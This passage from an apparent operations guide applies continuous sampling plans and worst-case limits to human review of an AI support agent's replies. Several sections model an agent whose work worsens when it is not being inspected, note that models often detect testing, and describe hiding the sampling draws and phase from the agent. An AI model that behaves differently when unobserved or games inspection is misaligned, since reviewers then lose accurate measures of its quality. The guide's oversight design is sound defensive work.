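| CSP-1, chance selection | 50 | 135 | 495 | 37 | 15,700 |
| CSP-1, one from each block | 50 | 142 | 536 | 31 | 14,400 |
| CSP-1, chance selection | 100 | 169 | 780 | 16 | 12,500 |
| CSP-1, chance selection | 150 | 203 | 920 | 6 | 11,000 |
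| CSP-5 | 50 | 147 | 562 | 21 | 11,900 |
| CSP-5 | 100 | 186 | 819 | 9 | 10,600 |
| Full review | – | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 12,750 |

When defects cluster, a clearance number of 100 barely beats full review unless the reviewer also checks the block, even though 100 looked sensible for independent defects. CSP-5 with a clearance number of 100 is the cheapest plan in the table. If the team can't hold blocks, CSP-1 with a clearance number of 150 costs only about 400 dollars more per 1,000 tasks.

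### Looking back at released work

If the neighbours of a failed sample have already been released, the reviewer can still read them and correct any damage. The reviewer should follow the order of tasks within the same session or the same copy of the agent, since neighbours in a shared queue may come from copies with nothing wrong. Under the Markov model, the reviewer should work backwards from the failed task and stop at the first clean one, because the task before a clean one is defective only with probability *a*, or 0.2 percent for an agent with a 1 percent defect rate.

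With clusters of five and random selection, this search means reading three or four tasks on average and finding two or three defective ones. Searching back to the last clean sample, as MIL-STD-1916 requires after a critical failure, would mean reading 11 or 12 tasks and would usually find no more defective ones. If correcting a reply after release costs $300 and leaving it wrong costs $500, the shorter search saves about $500 and requires about $36 of reading. However, it does not change the AOQ.

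The other six or seven defective tasks are further back, so reading neighbours will not find them, but knowing the cause might help. If the failed sample quoted an out-of-date refund policy, the team can search for every refund reply since the policy changed, regardless of which copy wrote it or how many clean tasks came in between. Similarly, Anthropic could describe its routing fault by the server that had handled each request.

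Such a search is possible only if the system has recorded the right details for unread tasks as well as read ones. These include the session, the copy of the agent, the versions of the model and instructions, the tools the agent called and the documents it retrieved. The team should also check a few tasks that don't match the suspected cause. If those contain the same error, the diagnosis is too narrow and the team has to widen the search.

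## When quality changes or the agent responds to inspection

Clustered defects make Dodge's formulas inaccurate even if the agent's overall defect rate stays constant, but the rate can also change. It may jump because somebody changed the model, the instructions or the servers. It may also differ between full inspection and sampling if the agent's work depends on which phase is running. A single jump adds a limited number of defective tasks, but dependence on the phase can add more in every cycle.

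### How long a jump goes unnoticed

Suppose the support agent is in the sampling phase when its defect rate jumps to 20 percent. The reviewer reads one task in ten, so each task has a 2 percent chance (0.1 × 0.2) of being both selected and defective. On average, the first failed sample comes at the 50th task, two hours after the change at 25 tasks an hour. But the wait varies a lot. There is a 10 percent chance (0.98¹¹⁴) that 114 tasks, more than half a day's work, go by without a failed sample.

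| Defect rate after the jump | Average number of tasks until a sample fails | Number that pass without a failed sample one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 250 | 574 |
| 10% | 100 | 229 |
| 20% | 50 | 114 |
| 50% | 20 | 45 |
| 100% | 10 | 22 |

In every row, an average of nine defective tasks go out before the reviewer catches one, though this takes longer when the fault is mild. After that catch, an agent with a 20 percent defect rate has about one chance in 70,000 of completing 50 clean tasks at the first attempt, so the reviewer keeps reading everything until somebody fixes the fault. At 4 percent, the agent returns to the sampling phase after an average of 167 tasks, and another nine defective tasks go out on average in each cycle until the fault ends.

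A failed sample is weak evidence of a change, since one occurs about once a week even at a defect rate of 1 percent. The fully inspected tasks that follow are much better evidence. The next 20 will include at least two defective tasks 93 percent of the time if the rate is 20 percent, but less than 2 percent of the time if it is still 1 percent. A team could reasonably treat two defects in those 20 tasks as a reason to look for a cause at once, long before full inspection reaches 200 tasks.

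### Falls in quality that nobody announced

A team that knows about an update can restart full inspection the same day, but it cannot do this when a supplier makes a harmful change without realising it is harmful.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, went through two such episodes in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes. The first lowered the default for how much the model reasons, which the company had explained inside the product. The second was a bug that was live from March 26 to April 10. After a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code review, several kinds of automated tests and use by Anthropic's staff had all failed to catch the bug. Anthropic took more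 than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The third change was a single instruction that limited the length of the agent's messages. Anthropic added it on April 16, after weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Broader tests then showed a 3 percent drop on one evaluation, and the company withdrew the instruction on April 20. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that the reported symptoms varied widely because each change affected different users at different times.

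Those changes did not affect customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's API, but the serving faults of the previous summer did. The routing bug began on August 5, 2025, and spread on August 29, when engineers made a routine load-balancing change. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because the model often recovers well from isolated mistakes. In both years, the company at first found it hard to tell the complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

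A team that reads a random tenth of its own output can check quality without relying on its supplier's tests or on customer complaints. How quickly the check detects a problem depends on how far quality falls. Suppose every misrouted request had produced a defective support task, which is harsher than what happened. In the first weeks, when the bug hit 0.8 percent of requests, the agent's defect rate would have risen from 1 percent to about 1.8 percent, and the reviewer's load from 155 tasks a week to about 215, an increase few teams would notice. In the worst hour, when the bug hit 16 percent of requests, the defect rate would have been about 17 percent. If that rate had lasted, the reviewer would have found a defective task within about 60 tasks of output on average.

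### Counting the extra defects

The AOQL gives no indication of how bad the days after a jump can be. In 1964 Hillier proposed a measure that does, which Hryniewicz explains. The process runs at an acceptable defect rate and then suddenly jumps to an unacceptable one. Start from any moment and count the defective units that go out unread among the next *L*. If the AOQL held over every stretch, this count would average at most *L* × AOQL. Hillier's average extra defectives limit (AEDL) is the smallest number for which

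average count ≤ AEDL + *L* × AOQL

is true for every *L*, every starting moment and every pair of rates before and after the jump.

For CSP-1, the worst case is a jump to 100 percent during the sampling phase, because defective units then go out as fast as possible. The first unit goes out unread with probability 1 − *f*. The second does so only if the reviewer selected neither of the first two, which has probability (1 − *f*)², and so on. Over *L* units the average count is

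(1/*f* − 1) × [1 − (1 − *f*)ᴸ].

Each further unit adds (1 − *f*)ᴸ to the count and one AOQL to the allowance, so the excess over the allowance grows as long as (1 − *f*)ᴸ exceeds the AOQL. For the support agent, 0.9ᴸ stays above 2.16 percent up to *L* = 36. By then the count averages 8.80 and the allowance is 0.78, so the AEDL is about 8.

If the defect rate jumps to 100 percent during sampling, the plan releases an average of nine defective tasks over the next day's 200 tasks, about twice the 4.3 that the AOQL would allow. Over the next 10,000 tasks, the AOQL would allow 216, so those nine hardly matter. For multi-level plans, the lowest sampling fraction replaces *f*. With the same AOQL, a plan that has relaxed to reviewing 1 task in 40 has an AEDL of about 35.

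The measure covers one jump, but jumps can recur. Suppose a tool breaks after every 300 good tasks and spoils every task until a sample fails, when the team repairs it immediately. Each breakdown releases an average of nine defective tasks and the reviewer catches one more, so a round takes about 310 tasks and 2.9 percent of the output is defective. That is above the AOQL of 2.16 percent, even though the timing of the breakdowns is unrelated to the inspection phase. The percentage rises as breakdowns become more frequent, and it is highest if the tool breaks after exactly 50 good tasks, just as sampling begins. Nine tasks in every 60, or 15 percent, then go out defective.

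### The limit without statistical control

That 15 percent is the unrestricted AOQL that Lieberman introduced in 1953. It comes from a process that works perfectly under full inspection and produces only defective units during sampling. Full inspection then takes exactly *i* units. The sampling phase lasts until the reviewer selects a unit, which takes 1/*f* units on average. The reviewer corrects that last unit and the others go out defective, so

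unrestricted AOQL = (1/*f* − 1) / (1/*f* + *i*).

No other pattern of defects can do worse. The sampling phase ends when the reviewer catches a defect, and however the defects arrive, the reviewer misses an average of 1/*f* − 1 for each one caught. The phase therefore contains an average of 1/*f* defective units and must be at least that long on average. Full inspection must last at least *i* units. This argument assumes that the reviewer selects each unit at random, the case for which Derman and colleagues derived the limit in 1959.

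The next table applies both measures to five of the pairs that ASTM lists for an AOQL of 1.90 percent.

| Sampling fraction | Clearance number | AEDL | Unrestricted AOQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 15 | 0.9 | 5.9% |
| 1/5 | 38 | 3.6 | 9.3% |
| 1/10 | 57 | 8.1 | 13.4% |
| 1/25 | 86 | 22 | 21.6% |
| 1/100 | 135 | 90 | 42.1% |

These plans perform almost the same when the defect rate is constant, but in the worst case the last one releases seven times as many defective units as the first.

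A team could insist on a 2 percent limit for the average outgoing defect rate, whatever the agent does. With a sampling fraction of 1 in 10, this requires a clearance number of 440, found by solving 9/(10 + *i*) = 0.02. At a defect rate of 1 percent, full inspection would then last about 8,200 tasks on average, or eight weeks, and the reviewer would read 90 percent of the output. Raising the sampling fraction to 1 in 3 lowers the clearance number to 97, but the reviewer still reads 57 percent of the tasks, compared with 15.5 percent under the original settings. For most teams, this is too much reading to protect against a pattern that may never occur.

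### An opponent who knows the phase

White (1965), in *Markovian Decision Models for the Evaluation of a Large Class*, treated the worst case as a decision problem. The source of the defects, which White calls Nature, knows where the inspector is in the plan and decides whether the next unit will be defective. It tries to get as many defective units as possible into the output over the long run. Linear programming, a standard method for finding the best choice under constraints, gives Nature's best decision at each point in the plan. White's method works for a large family of plans based on Dodge's, including CSP-2 to CSP-5 and the multi-level plans.

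Under CSP-1, the opponent can make at most 15 percent of outgoing tasks defective, which is Lieberman's limit. CSP-2 can let more through because two samples must fail before full inspection resumes. With *i* = *k* = 50, as many as 18 defective tasks can go out in every 70, or 26 percent. CSP-5 lets through less than either because the reviewer checks the rest of the block after a failed sample, and so catches most of the defects when an opponent spoils many tasks in one block. The formula by Derman and colleagues gives CSP-5 a limit of 8.4 percent with the support agent's settings.

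Hryniewicz reports that critics often reject the unrestricted AOQL because it describes "hardly realistic conditions", and considers Hillier's single jump a much more realistic model. The objection seems right for factories. Wear on a cutting tool doesn't depend on whether an inspector is measuring every part or every tenth one, and nothing on the shop floor corresponds to an omniscient "evil demon" who knows which is happening. Most problems with an agent are also unrelated to inspection. For example, a bug in a supplier's routing software occurs regardless of which phase a customer's review plan has reached.

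The objection is weaker for an agent's own behaviour, because the agent can receive information about the inspection phase. During full inspection, every reply waits for a reviewer, and corrections may be added directly to the agent's conversation. Its next few replies may improve because of those corrections alone, then get worse when sampling begins and corrections become rare. Recent models also often detect when they are being tested.

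The dependence does not have to be extreme to push the outgoing defect rate above the AOQL. Suppose the agent's defect rate is 1 percent during full inspection and 4 percent during sampling. A cycle then has 65 tasks under full inspection and 250 under sampling, and nine of the 315 go out defective, or 2.9 percent. If the agent's defect rate during sampling is 10 percent instead, 5.4 percent of tasks go out defective. Both outgoing rates are far below 15 percent, but they exceed the 2.16 percent AOQL that a team would quote from Dodge's formulas.

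### Plans that keep their limit

In 1945, two years after Dodge's paper, Wald and Wolfowitz published plans whose limit does not depend on statistical control. In the simplest plan, the inspector divides the output into batches, divides each batch into *B* blocks of 1/*f* units, and takes one unit at random from each block in turn. If the number of defective samples reaches *m*, the inspector reads every unit in the remaining blocks of that batch. The next batch begins with sampling and a count of zero.

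For the support agent, a batch could be 90 blocks of ten tasks, with *m* equal to 2. If the second defective sample is in block 30, the reviewer reads all 600 tasks in blocks 31 to 90. If the batch ends with at most one defective sample, the reviewer reads 90 of the 900 tasks.

Girshick gives a short proof that this works. Take one block of ten tasks, of which *d* are defective. The reviewer picks one at random and corrects it if necessary, so the average number caught is *d*/10 and the average number that go out is the other 9*d*/10. Whatever *d* is, the second average is nine times the first. The number *d* may depend on everything that happened in earlier blocks, as long as it doesn't depend on the draw that the reviewer is about to make. The rule for ending the sampling cannot upset the ratio either, because the reviewer decides whether to sample a block before drawing from it. Over the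 sampled part of the batch, then, the average number released is nine times the average number caught, and the reviewer never catches more than *m* before reading everything. At most 9*m* defective tasks go out on average from a batch of 10*B*. In general,

unrestricted AOQL = (1 − *f*) × *m*/*B*.

With *m* = 2 and *B* = 90, the limit is 0.9 × 2/90, or 2 percent. Wald and Wolfowitz wrote that even Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules one by one in a physics thought experiment, could not make the output exceed the limit if it took charge of production.

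Girshick's own plan, which the Census Bureau used for card punching, does not use batches. The inspector samples one unit from each block until *m* samples have been defective, then counts the blocks that have gone by. If there were fewer than *B*, the inspector reads the following blocks in full until the total reaches *B*. The inspector then starts a new count. Every round therefore catches exactly *m* defective samples, releases nine times as many defective units on average, and covers at least *B* blocks, so the limit is the same.

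The table compares these two plans (*m* = 2 and *B* = 90 for both) with three versions of CSP-1 at constant defect rates. The last column gives the number of defective tasks that go out per 1,000 when the defect rate is 10 percent.

| Plan | Unrestricted AOQL | Tasks read per 1,000 at 1% | At 4% | At 10% | Defective tasks released at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSP-1 (50, 1 in 10) | 15% | 155 | 461 | 956 | 4.4 |
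| CSP-1 (440, 1 in 10) | 2% | 902 | almost all | almost all | under 0.1 |
| CSP-1 (97, 1 in 3) | 2% | 570 | 963 | almost all | under 0.1 |
| Wald–Wolfowitz | 2% | 177 | 536 | 800 | 20 |
| Girshick | 2% | 134 | 519 | 800 | 20 |

For an agent with a 1 percent defect rate, Girshick's plan provides the 2 percent guarantee with about a seventh of the reading that CSP-1 needs at a clearance number of 440. It also needs slightly less reading than the original settings, which provide a far weaker guarantee.

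The saving comes from giving full inspection a fixed length and not requiring it to end with a clean run, a rule that works poorly when the agent is bad. The reviewer reads just enough to bring the average down to the limit and then returns to sampling, even if half of the last hundred tasks were wrong. Under the Wald–Wolfowitz plan, the AOQ keeps rising with the defect rate and reaches its maximum when every unit is defective. Hryniewicz considers this a flaw because the plan gives no protection against bad quality in the worst conditions.

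A team that knows its costs should judge plans by them. Girshick instead considered it wasteful to pay for better output than the limit requires, which may be true of card punching. But at a steady 10 percent, Girshick's plan costs the support team about 22,000 dollars per 1,000 tasks, compared with about 16,550 for CSP-1 and 15,000 for full review.

Later statisticians tried to fix this. Under Read and Beattie's 1961 version, when the number of defective samples reaches *m*, the inspector checks every unit in the blocks already sampled, instead of the remaining ones, and then starts a new batch. Under one of Shahani's 1979 versions, the inspector checks the entire batch. Both lower the AOQL, but to use either, the team would have to hold a batch of replies for up to a week. According to Hryniewicz, nobody knows how Read and Beattie's version performs when quality varies over time, and varying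 quality is the reason for leaving CSP-1.

### Good averages and bad days

Girshick also warned that although the demon cannot break the limit, it can choose where the defects fall and make the output so "highly variable and spotty" that the guarantee loses most of its value.

This can happen even without a demon. Suppose the support agent has a steady defect rate of 20 percent under Girshick's plan. It takes 100 tasks on average for two samples to fail, and by then 18 defective tasks have gone out. The reviewer then reads the next 800 tasks in full, so no defective tasks go out. Sampling then resumes and the cycle repeats. The average is 2 percent, which meets the plan's guarantee, but customers get bad answers 18 percent of the time for half a day and then none for the next four days.

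A long run without defective samples lets more defective tasks through when the agent later deteriorates. If the agent has gone through 150 blocks without a defective sample and then deteriorates, the first two defects the reviewer catches come after more than 90 blocks, so they only start a new count. Full inspection begins after the reviewer catches two more. On average, 36 defective tasks go out before then, four times as many as under CSP-1.

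In the Wald–Wolfowitz plan, the order of the blocks within a batch does not affect the average number of defective tasks released. Suppose ten blocks are entirely defective and the other 80 are perfect. If the bad blocks come first, the reviewer catches two defective tasks, releases 18, and then reads the other 88 blocks. If they come last, 18 are also released, but only eight blocks are left to read. According to Girshick, quality is most uneven when the blocks run from best to worst, as they would with an agent that gradually deteriorates. For a given average defect rate, the AOQ is lowest when the rate is the same in every block.

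A third plan in the same family gives the most credit for good work. The inspector keeps sampling as long as the number of defective samples stays below a boundary that rises steadily with the number of samples. For the support agent, the boundary could start at 2 and rise by 1 for every 45 samples, and the inspector would fully inspect 90 blocks whenever the count reaches it. The unrestricted AOQL is again 2 percent, and Girshick describes this as the plan that meets a given limit with the least inspection when the process is under statistical control. But after 450 samples without a defect, the boundary has risen to 12. If the agent then fails, more than 100 defective tasks go out on average before full inspection begins. Girshick therefore advises against the plan where uneven quality matters, and suggests adding a lower boundary. When the record is good enough to reach it, the inspector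 starts again from zero, which removes the credit. The lower boundary usually adds little inspection.

Smaller blocks also make the output more even, because the reviewer catches defects sooner, but they require more reading when the agent is good. In a later report, Girshick warned that with very large blocks "the long run may be very long indeed". A compromise in both papers is to use two block sizes, a small one after any round that called for full inspection and a large one after a round that did not.

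None of this makes a convincing case for replacing CSP-1 for the support agent. The team would gain a guarantee against behaviour that depends on the plan's phase, but lose CSP-1's quick response to ordinary faults and its almost complete review of a bad agent. It is usually easier to stop the agent's work from depending on the phase.

### Keeping the draws and the phase hidden

Both proofs require that nothing about a task depends on whether the reviewer is about to select it. Reading every tenth task breaks this requirement. If defects fell only at the nine unread positions, every sampled task would pass and 90 percent of the output could be defective, whatever the clearance number. Random selection removes the problem if the random numbers stay private. Software outside the agent should make the draw only after the agent has finished the task, so that the agent cannot learn the result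 while it is working.

Choosing one task from each block of ten is still a good default for a support queue. If the agent might learn which tasks were selected before, selecting each task independently is safer because past selections then don't help predict the next one. Independent selection does occasionally leave a long gap between reviews.

Hiding the phase takes more care, because full inspection affects several things at once:

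- The agent's instructions and tools should be the same in both phases, and no ticket it can open should show whether anyone has reviewed a reply.
- Every draft should wait the same length of time before it goes out, say an hour, whether or not somebody reads it. This is acceptable for email but not for live chat.
- Corrections should go back to the agent on a fixed schedule, such as once a week, instead of during the session in which the reviewer made them.

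The last of these has a real drawback, because an agent that gets feedback a week late keeps making the same mistakes in the meantime. Teams that prefer quicker feedback should expect better work under full inspection than during sampling, and they should not quote Dodge's AOQL.

The reviewer can use the plan's records to check whether the agent's defect rate differs between full inspection and sampling. If the rate is the same in both phases, the reviewer should find about the same share of defective tasks in each over many cycles. If the support agent's rate is 1 percent under full inspection and 10 percent during sampling, then in four weeks the reviewer would find about 16 defective tasks among the 1,580 read under full inspection and about 24 among the 240 sampled. Chance could not plausibly produce such a gap. A difference between rates of 1 and 4 percent would take longer to establish.

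Such a gap doesn't prove that the agent is responding to inspection. Nearly all the defects will also fall in the sampling phase if a tool breaks from time to time and the team repairs it as soon as a sample fails. The team should first look at what went wrong in the failed samples. If the failures share an outside cause, the team should fix it. If they don't, and the gap persists after the team has hidden the phase as well as it can, the only limit it can honestly quote for CSP-1 is 15 percent. It should then choose between Girshick's plan and reading everything.

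## Running the plan with human reviewers

The closest precedent for people reviewing an agent's output is the sampling inspection of clerical work. Government statistical agencies employed large staffs to assign code numbers to written answers, such as occupations on census forms and causes of death on death certificates. The records arrived steadily, each needed some judgement, and a second person could check the result without destroying it. Girshick described an early example of such inspection, a US Census Bureau plan, in 1948. Later accounts from three countries describe how well the checkers performed.

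### What the statistical agencies found

Statistics Canada gave each clerk, or each group of clerks with similar error rates, a separate sampling plan. Booth and Mudryk, in *Statistical Quality Control at Statistics Canada*, explain that this was because error rates differed considerably more between clerks than within one clerk's work over time. Every month the agency estimated each clerk's error rate from past inspections and assigned a plan to match, so inspectors read less of an accurate clerk's work. Most of these plans used batches, but one operation with continuous work used the Wald–Wolfowitz plan, and the agency's statisticians recommended CSP-1 for another in which records arrived one at a time and could not be batched.

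The US National Center for Health Statistics coded the medical conditions on almost two million death certificates a year. *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding* (Harris and French, 1980) describes how it checked the coding. After one coder had finished a lot of 2,000 to 4,000 certificates, two others coded a tenth of them again without seeing the first coder's work. A computer compared the three sets and treated a code as correct if at least two coders had chosen it. The lot passed if the first coder's error rate was 5 percent or less. Otherwise, a fourth coder redid the whole lot. Harris reported in *An Overview of the Quality Control Program* that the average error rate each year from 1980 to 1982 was between 2.8 and 3.0 percent.

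The center used this double coding because checkers who can see the original answer tend to accept it. In some studies Harris cites, they accepted up to 70 percent of the wrong codes. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, gives a rule of thumb that they accept half. In one sample from the 1965 Swedish census, checkers removed 53 percent of the errors in coding each person's relationship to the head of the household, an easy item, but only 34 percent of the errors in coding industries. Misses on this scale can make a sampling plan almost useless. Harris calculated that a batch with 14 percent errors would pass one of the center's tests about 5 percent of the time if checkers caught every error, and 71 percent of the time if they missed half.

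Independent checking is expensive, though. In 1982 the center began using a third coder only when the first two disagreed. It also cut the sample from about 900 codes to 90, and the two changes reduced the annual cost by 75 percent. With the smaller sample, a batch with a 10 percent error rate had a 30 percent chance of passing, up from almost none. Statistics Canada found fully independent checks too costly and complicated to sustain in most of its coding work.

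The Census Bureau decided that it had relied too much on inspection. According to its *Effectiveness of Quality Assurance* (1993), finding and repairing errors had not been completely successful in the 1980 census. For 1990 the bureau put more effort into simple procedures, tests at the end of training and prompt feedback, because it thought feedback given two weeks after the work did little good.

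### Which lessons apply to agents

Twenty copies of an agent with the same model, instructions and tools are more like one clerk than 20, so it makes sense to review them under one plan rather than give each its own. If the instructions contain a mistake, every copy makes it. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, warn of the same problem on platforms where a bank's staff build many agents from shared parts, because a faulty part can affect every agent at once. The large differences that Statistics Canada found between clerks are more likely to appear between agent versions, sets of instructions and task classes than between identical copies.

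Majority voting doesn't carry over either if the voters are copies of one agent. Lyberg notes that even with people, two coders who have overlooked an instruction can outvote one who has read it. Three copies of the support agent could all apply the same out-of-date refund policy, so their agreement wouldn't show that the refund decision was right.

Independent checking by people is still useful, but it needs adapting because two good replies to a customer rarely match word for word. The reviewer can work out the right outcome, such as how much refund the customer is due, before opening the draft, and then compare it with the draft's outcome. This takes longer than reading the draft first, so a team might reserve it for refunds and other tasks with a definite correct outcome.

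Feedback also works differently, because a clerk can learn from a correction, while an agent usually repeats the mistake until somebody changes its instructions, its tools or the model. One such change can correct every copy of the agent. The agencies' experience suggests looking at the instructions first. In a Swedish labour survey, coders were wholly to blame for only about 24 percent of the errors in coding industries, and most errors came from the code list or the coders' reference aids. After the 1970 census, Statistics Sweden merged some occupations that coders had trouble telling apart, such as chemists and physicists. The error rate for occupations fell from 13.5 percent to almost 8 percent in the 1975 census, although coders also had fewer items to handle that year.

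The findings about clerks apply most directly to the reviewers, who are people doing repetitive work that requires judgement. Their judgements will vary from one reviewer to another, and from one day to the next for the same reviewer. Lyberg cites cases in which coders who received the same records twice coded more than 10 percent of them differently the second time.

### The operating procedure

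One person should be responsible for the plan and have the authority to stop the agent. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, who observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents, argue that people can supervise an agent effectively only if they have the time, training and authority to act on what they find. With that settled, the procedure for the support agent has six steps:

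1. Write the acceptance criteria. Have two reviewers judge the same 50 old tasks separately, and rewrite any criterion on which they disagree. Fix the clearance number, the sampling fraction and the limits described below at the same time, so that nobody has to choose them in a crisis.
2. Start in full inspection with the clean run at zero. The system holds every task until a reviewer has passed it.
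3. Log every verdict, along with the phase, the length of the clean run, the reviewer, the minutes spent and the criterion that failed, if any. Log unread tasks too, with their phase and their chance of selection.
4. When the clean run reaches 50, begin sampling. After each task, software draws a random number to decide whether a person will read it.
5. If the review queue reaches its limit, stop giving the agent new tasks until there is room. Do not release held tasks to shorten the queue.
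6. Return to full inspection when a sample fails, and also whenever the model, the instructions or the tools change.

To give the reviewer exactly one task from each block of ten in step 4, the software selects the first task with probability 1/10. If it has not yet selected a task, it selects the second with probability 1/9, the third with probability 1/8, and so on, up to the tenth with probability 1. Each task has a 1 in 10 chance overall, and the software can make each selection after the agent has finished that task.

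Software should also change the phase, because a reviewer with a full queue is in a poor position to decide whether a failed sample counts. When Statistics Canada moved some of its data entry to small computers, the program showed the checker each sampled record, counted the errors and reported whether the lot had passed. If the lot had failed, the program made the checker go through the remaining records.

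Any other checks on the agent's work should stay the same in both phases. ASTM lets the customer object if the supplier's own checks make the product better during full inspection than it is likely to be during sampling. This could happen if a developer looked over the drafts before they reached the reviewer and stopped once sampling began.

### What counts as a change

ASTM allows sampling only while production conditions are stable. Full inspection resumes after disruptions such as innovations, significant changes in materials, strikes and retooling, or after an interruption of more than three working days. The ordinary ends of shifts and weeks don't count. The three-day rule is worth keeping for agents because refund policies, prices and the systems an agent uses may change during a break, even though the agent doesn't get out of practice.

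Hsu and colleagues apply a similar principle to the evidence that a bank collects about an agent. They separate changes that invalidate the evidence, changes that call for a partial retest and changes that don't matter. A new model or access to a tool with more serious consequences would usually belong to the first group. A partial retest is easy to arrange when each task class has its own plan. If the team edits only the refund policy, it can restart the plan for refunds and leave password resets in the sampling phase.

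Small edits to the instructions are harder to classify. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models are sensitive to small changes in wording, so a developer's opinion that an edit is harmless is weak evidence. The costs assumed earlier are a better basis for deciding whether to restart full inspection. If an edit does no harm and the defect rate stays at 1 percent, restarting costs about 360 dollars more than it saves. If the edit raises the rate to 10 percent and the team keeps sampling, it releases about nine defective tasks that full inspection would have caught, and loses about 3,150 dollars after subtracting the cost of the extra reading. Restarting is therefore cheaper if more than about one edit in ten does that much damage.

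### How many reviewers the plan needs

The support agent's reviewers read 100 tasks in a week of uninterrupted sampling and all 1,000 in a week of full inspection. If the ten dollars assumed for each review pays for 12 minutes of a reviewer's time, sampling takes 20 hours a week, or half of one person's working week, and full inspection takes 200 hours, or five people working full time.

One reviewer can read 200 tasks a week, which is enough in the long run if the defect rate stays below about 1.6 percent. Two reviewers are enough up to about 3.5 percent, and three up to about 5.1 percent. But these averages make the problem look easier than it is, because the reading comes in bursts. The next table shows an average period of full inspection if the agent keeps producing 25 tasks an hour and the queue starts empty.

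| Defect rate | Tasks in full inspection | Hours with one reviewer | Tasks then waiting | Hours with three reviewers | Tasks then waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 | 13 | 260 | 4 | 43 |
| 4% | 167 | 33 | 670 | 11 | 110 |
| 10% | 1,930 | 386 | 7,700 | 129 | 1,290 |

Once sampling resumes, nine-tenths of the waiting tasks can go out immediately, but with one reviewer and a 1 percent defect rate, the customers at the front of the queue will have waited more than ten working hours. The larger clearance number recommended earlier makes the wait longer. With a clearance number of 100 and the same defect rate, full inspection lasts 173 tasks on average, or 35 hours of reading for one person.

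Spare capacity is the simplest remedy. ASTM allows these plans to be used only if enough people are at or near the point of inspection to begin full inspection quickly. For a support team, the reserve could be staff who normally answer customers and have practised judging drafts against the criteria. At a 1 percent defect rate, five reviewers would finish an average full inspection in less than three hours, and the team would need them about once a week.

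If there is no reserve reviewing capacity, the agent has to slow down. ASTM's rules call for reducing the flow of product until the inspectors can start checking everything. A team with one reviewer could let 40 drafts, a day's reading, build up and then give the agent only five new tasks an hour. Other customers would go to human staff or wait. This is unpleasant for a team that bought the agent to shorten its queues, but the drawback is at least visible.

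Releasing the overflow unread is worse, because the plan still appears to work. Suppose the defect rate is 10 percent, and during full inspection one reviewer reads five of every 25 tasks while the system releases the other 20. In the log, the agent is under full inspection almost all the time. Yet about 80 defective tasks per 1,000 reach customers, instead of the four or five that the plan allows at that defect rate. Booth and Mudryk report that the number of inspectors needed can fluctuate while total staff is fixed, which often tempts managers to sacrifice quality to meet a deadline.

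### When full inspection goes on too long

The limit of about 200 tasks suggested earlier is meant to keep a bad agent from occupying every reviewer for weeks. Work stops only when reviewers find a defect at or after task 200, because an agent that reaches the limit may be 30 tasks into a clean run that it will complete. Under ASTM's rules, the customer may then refuse further product until the supplier has removed the cause, and full inspection starts again from the beginning after the repair. *MIL-STD-1916* has a similar rule, which restarts inspection at its tightened stage.

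ASTM's limit depends on the plan. For a sampling fraction of 1 in 10, the limit is roughly four times the clearance number (352 units for a clearance number of 89, and 543 for 138). A team that raises its clearance number to 100 should therefore raise the limit to about 400 tasks.

A limit counted in tasks takes a long time to reach when there are few reviewers. One person needs a full week to read 200 tasks, and the first day's reading may already show that something is badly wrong. ASTM explicitly lets the supplier act before the limit is reached, so the team doesn't have to wait.

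When the limit is reached, the agent should stop taking new tasks while somebody looks for the cause. At a 10 percent defect rate, the reviewer will have found about 20 defective tasks by then, which is enough to see whether most of them involve the same tool, policy or type of request. At 4 percent, the reviewer will have found only about eight, so the cause may be less obvious. If one type of request accounts for most of the defects and nobody can fix it quickly, people can handle that type while the agent restarts on the rest.

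In a factory contract, the customer can stop acceptance. A team reviewing its own agent has no such outsider, and the manager who must stop the agent may also have a target for tickets closed. One answer is a separate quality department, which the Census Bureau tried in 1980, but its production and quality staff became adversaries. For 1990, it made production managers responsible for quality as well. For an agent, a sensible arrangement is to make one manager responsible for both output and quality, but have software apply the stop and require a written reason from anyone who overrides it.

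### Defects that reviewers miss

A careless reviewer lets defective tasks through and also helps the agent leave full inspection early. If the agent's defect rate is 10 percent and the reviewer misses half of the defects, the observed rate is only 5 percent. The agent then completes a run of 50 apparently clean tasks on one attempt in 13, compared with one in 194 under a perfect reviewer. The share of tasks read falls from 96 to 59 percent, and the outgoing defect rate rises from 0.4 percent to about 7 percent, more than three times the AOQL.

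ASTM addresses this with a second inspector, who rechecks at least the sampling fraction of the units that passed full inspection. The rule comes from *MIL-STD-1235B*, the edition before *MIL-STD-1235C* (1988). If the second inspector finds a defect, the clean run starts again from zero and the supplier must improve the inspection. After a second such defect in the same period of full inspection, the customer may stop accepting the product. The recheck is useful but limited. If a second person reads one in ten of the tasks passed by the careless reviewer above, and misses nothing, they will find a defect in only about a quarter of the false clean runs. The second reviewer should also work without seeing the first verdict, given how often the statistical agencies' checkers simply agreed with it.

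Planted errors measure a reviewer more directly. The team puts drafts with known defects into the queue, records whether the reviewer catches them, and blocks the system from ever sending them. The idea is old. Harris cites a 1959 paper on estimating error rates with "controlled errors", and Swedish coders practised on records whose correct codes were known before they began on the 1970 census. Hsu and colleagues propose the same test for people who approve an agent's actions. The team can easily get good test drafts by reusing defective ones that reviewers caught earlier, with the customers' details changed.

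Ten planted errors are enough to identify a very careless reviewer. Someone who catches half of all defects has about a 1 percent chance of spotting nine or more of the ten, while someone who catches 95 percent has a 91 percent chance. If five errors are planted each week, the test takes two weeks and adds an hour of reading per week. Planted errors that the reviewer catches should not count as defects, because they would send a good agent back to full inspection. If the reviewer misses one during full inspection, it seems right to follow ASTM's rule for the second inspector and restart the clean run, because the tasks already counted may contain other missed defects.

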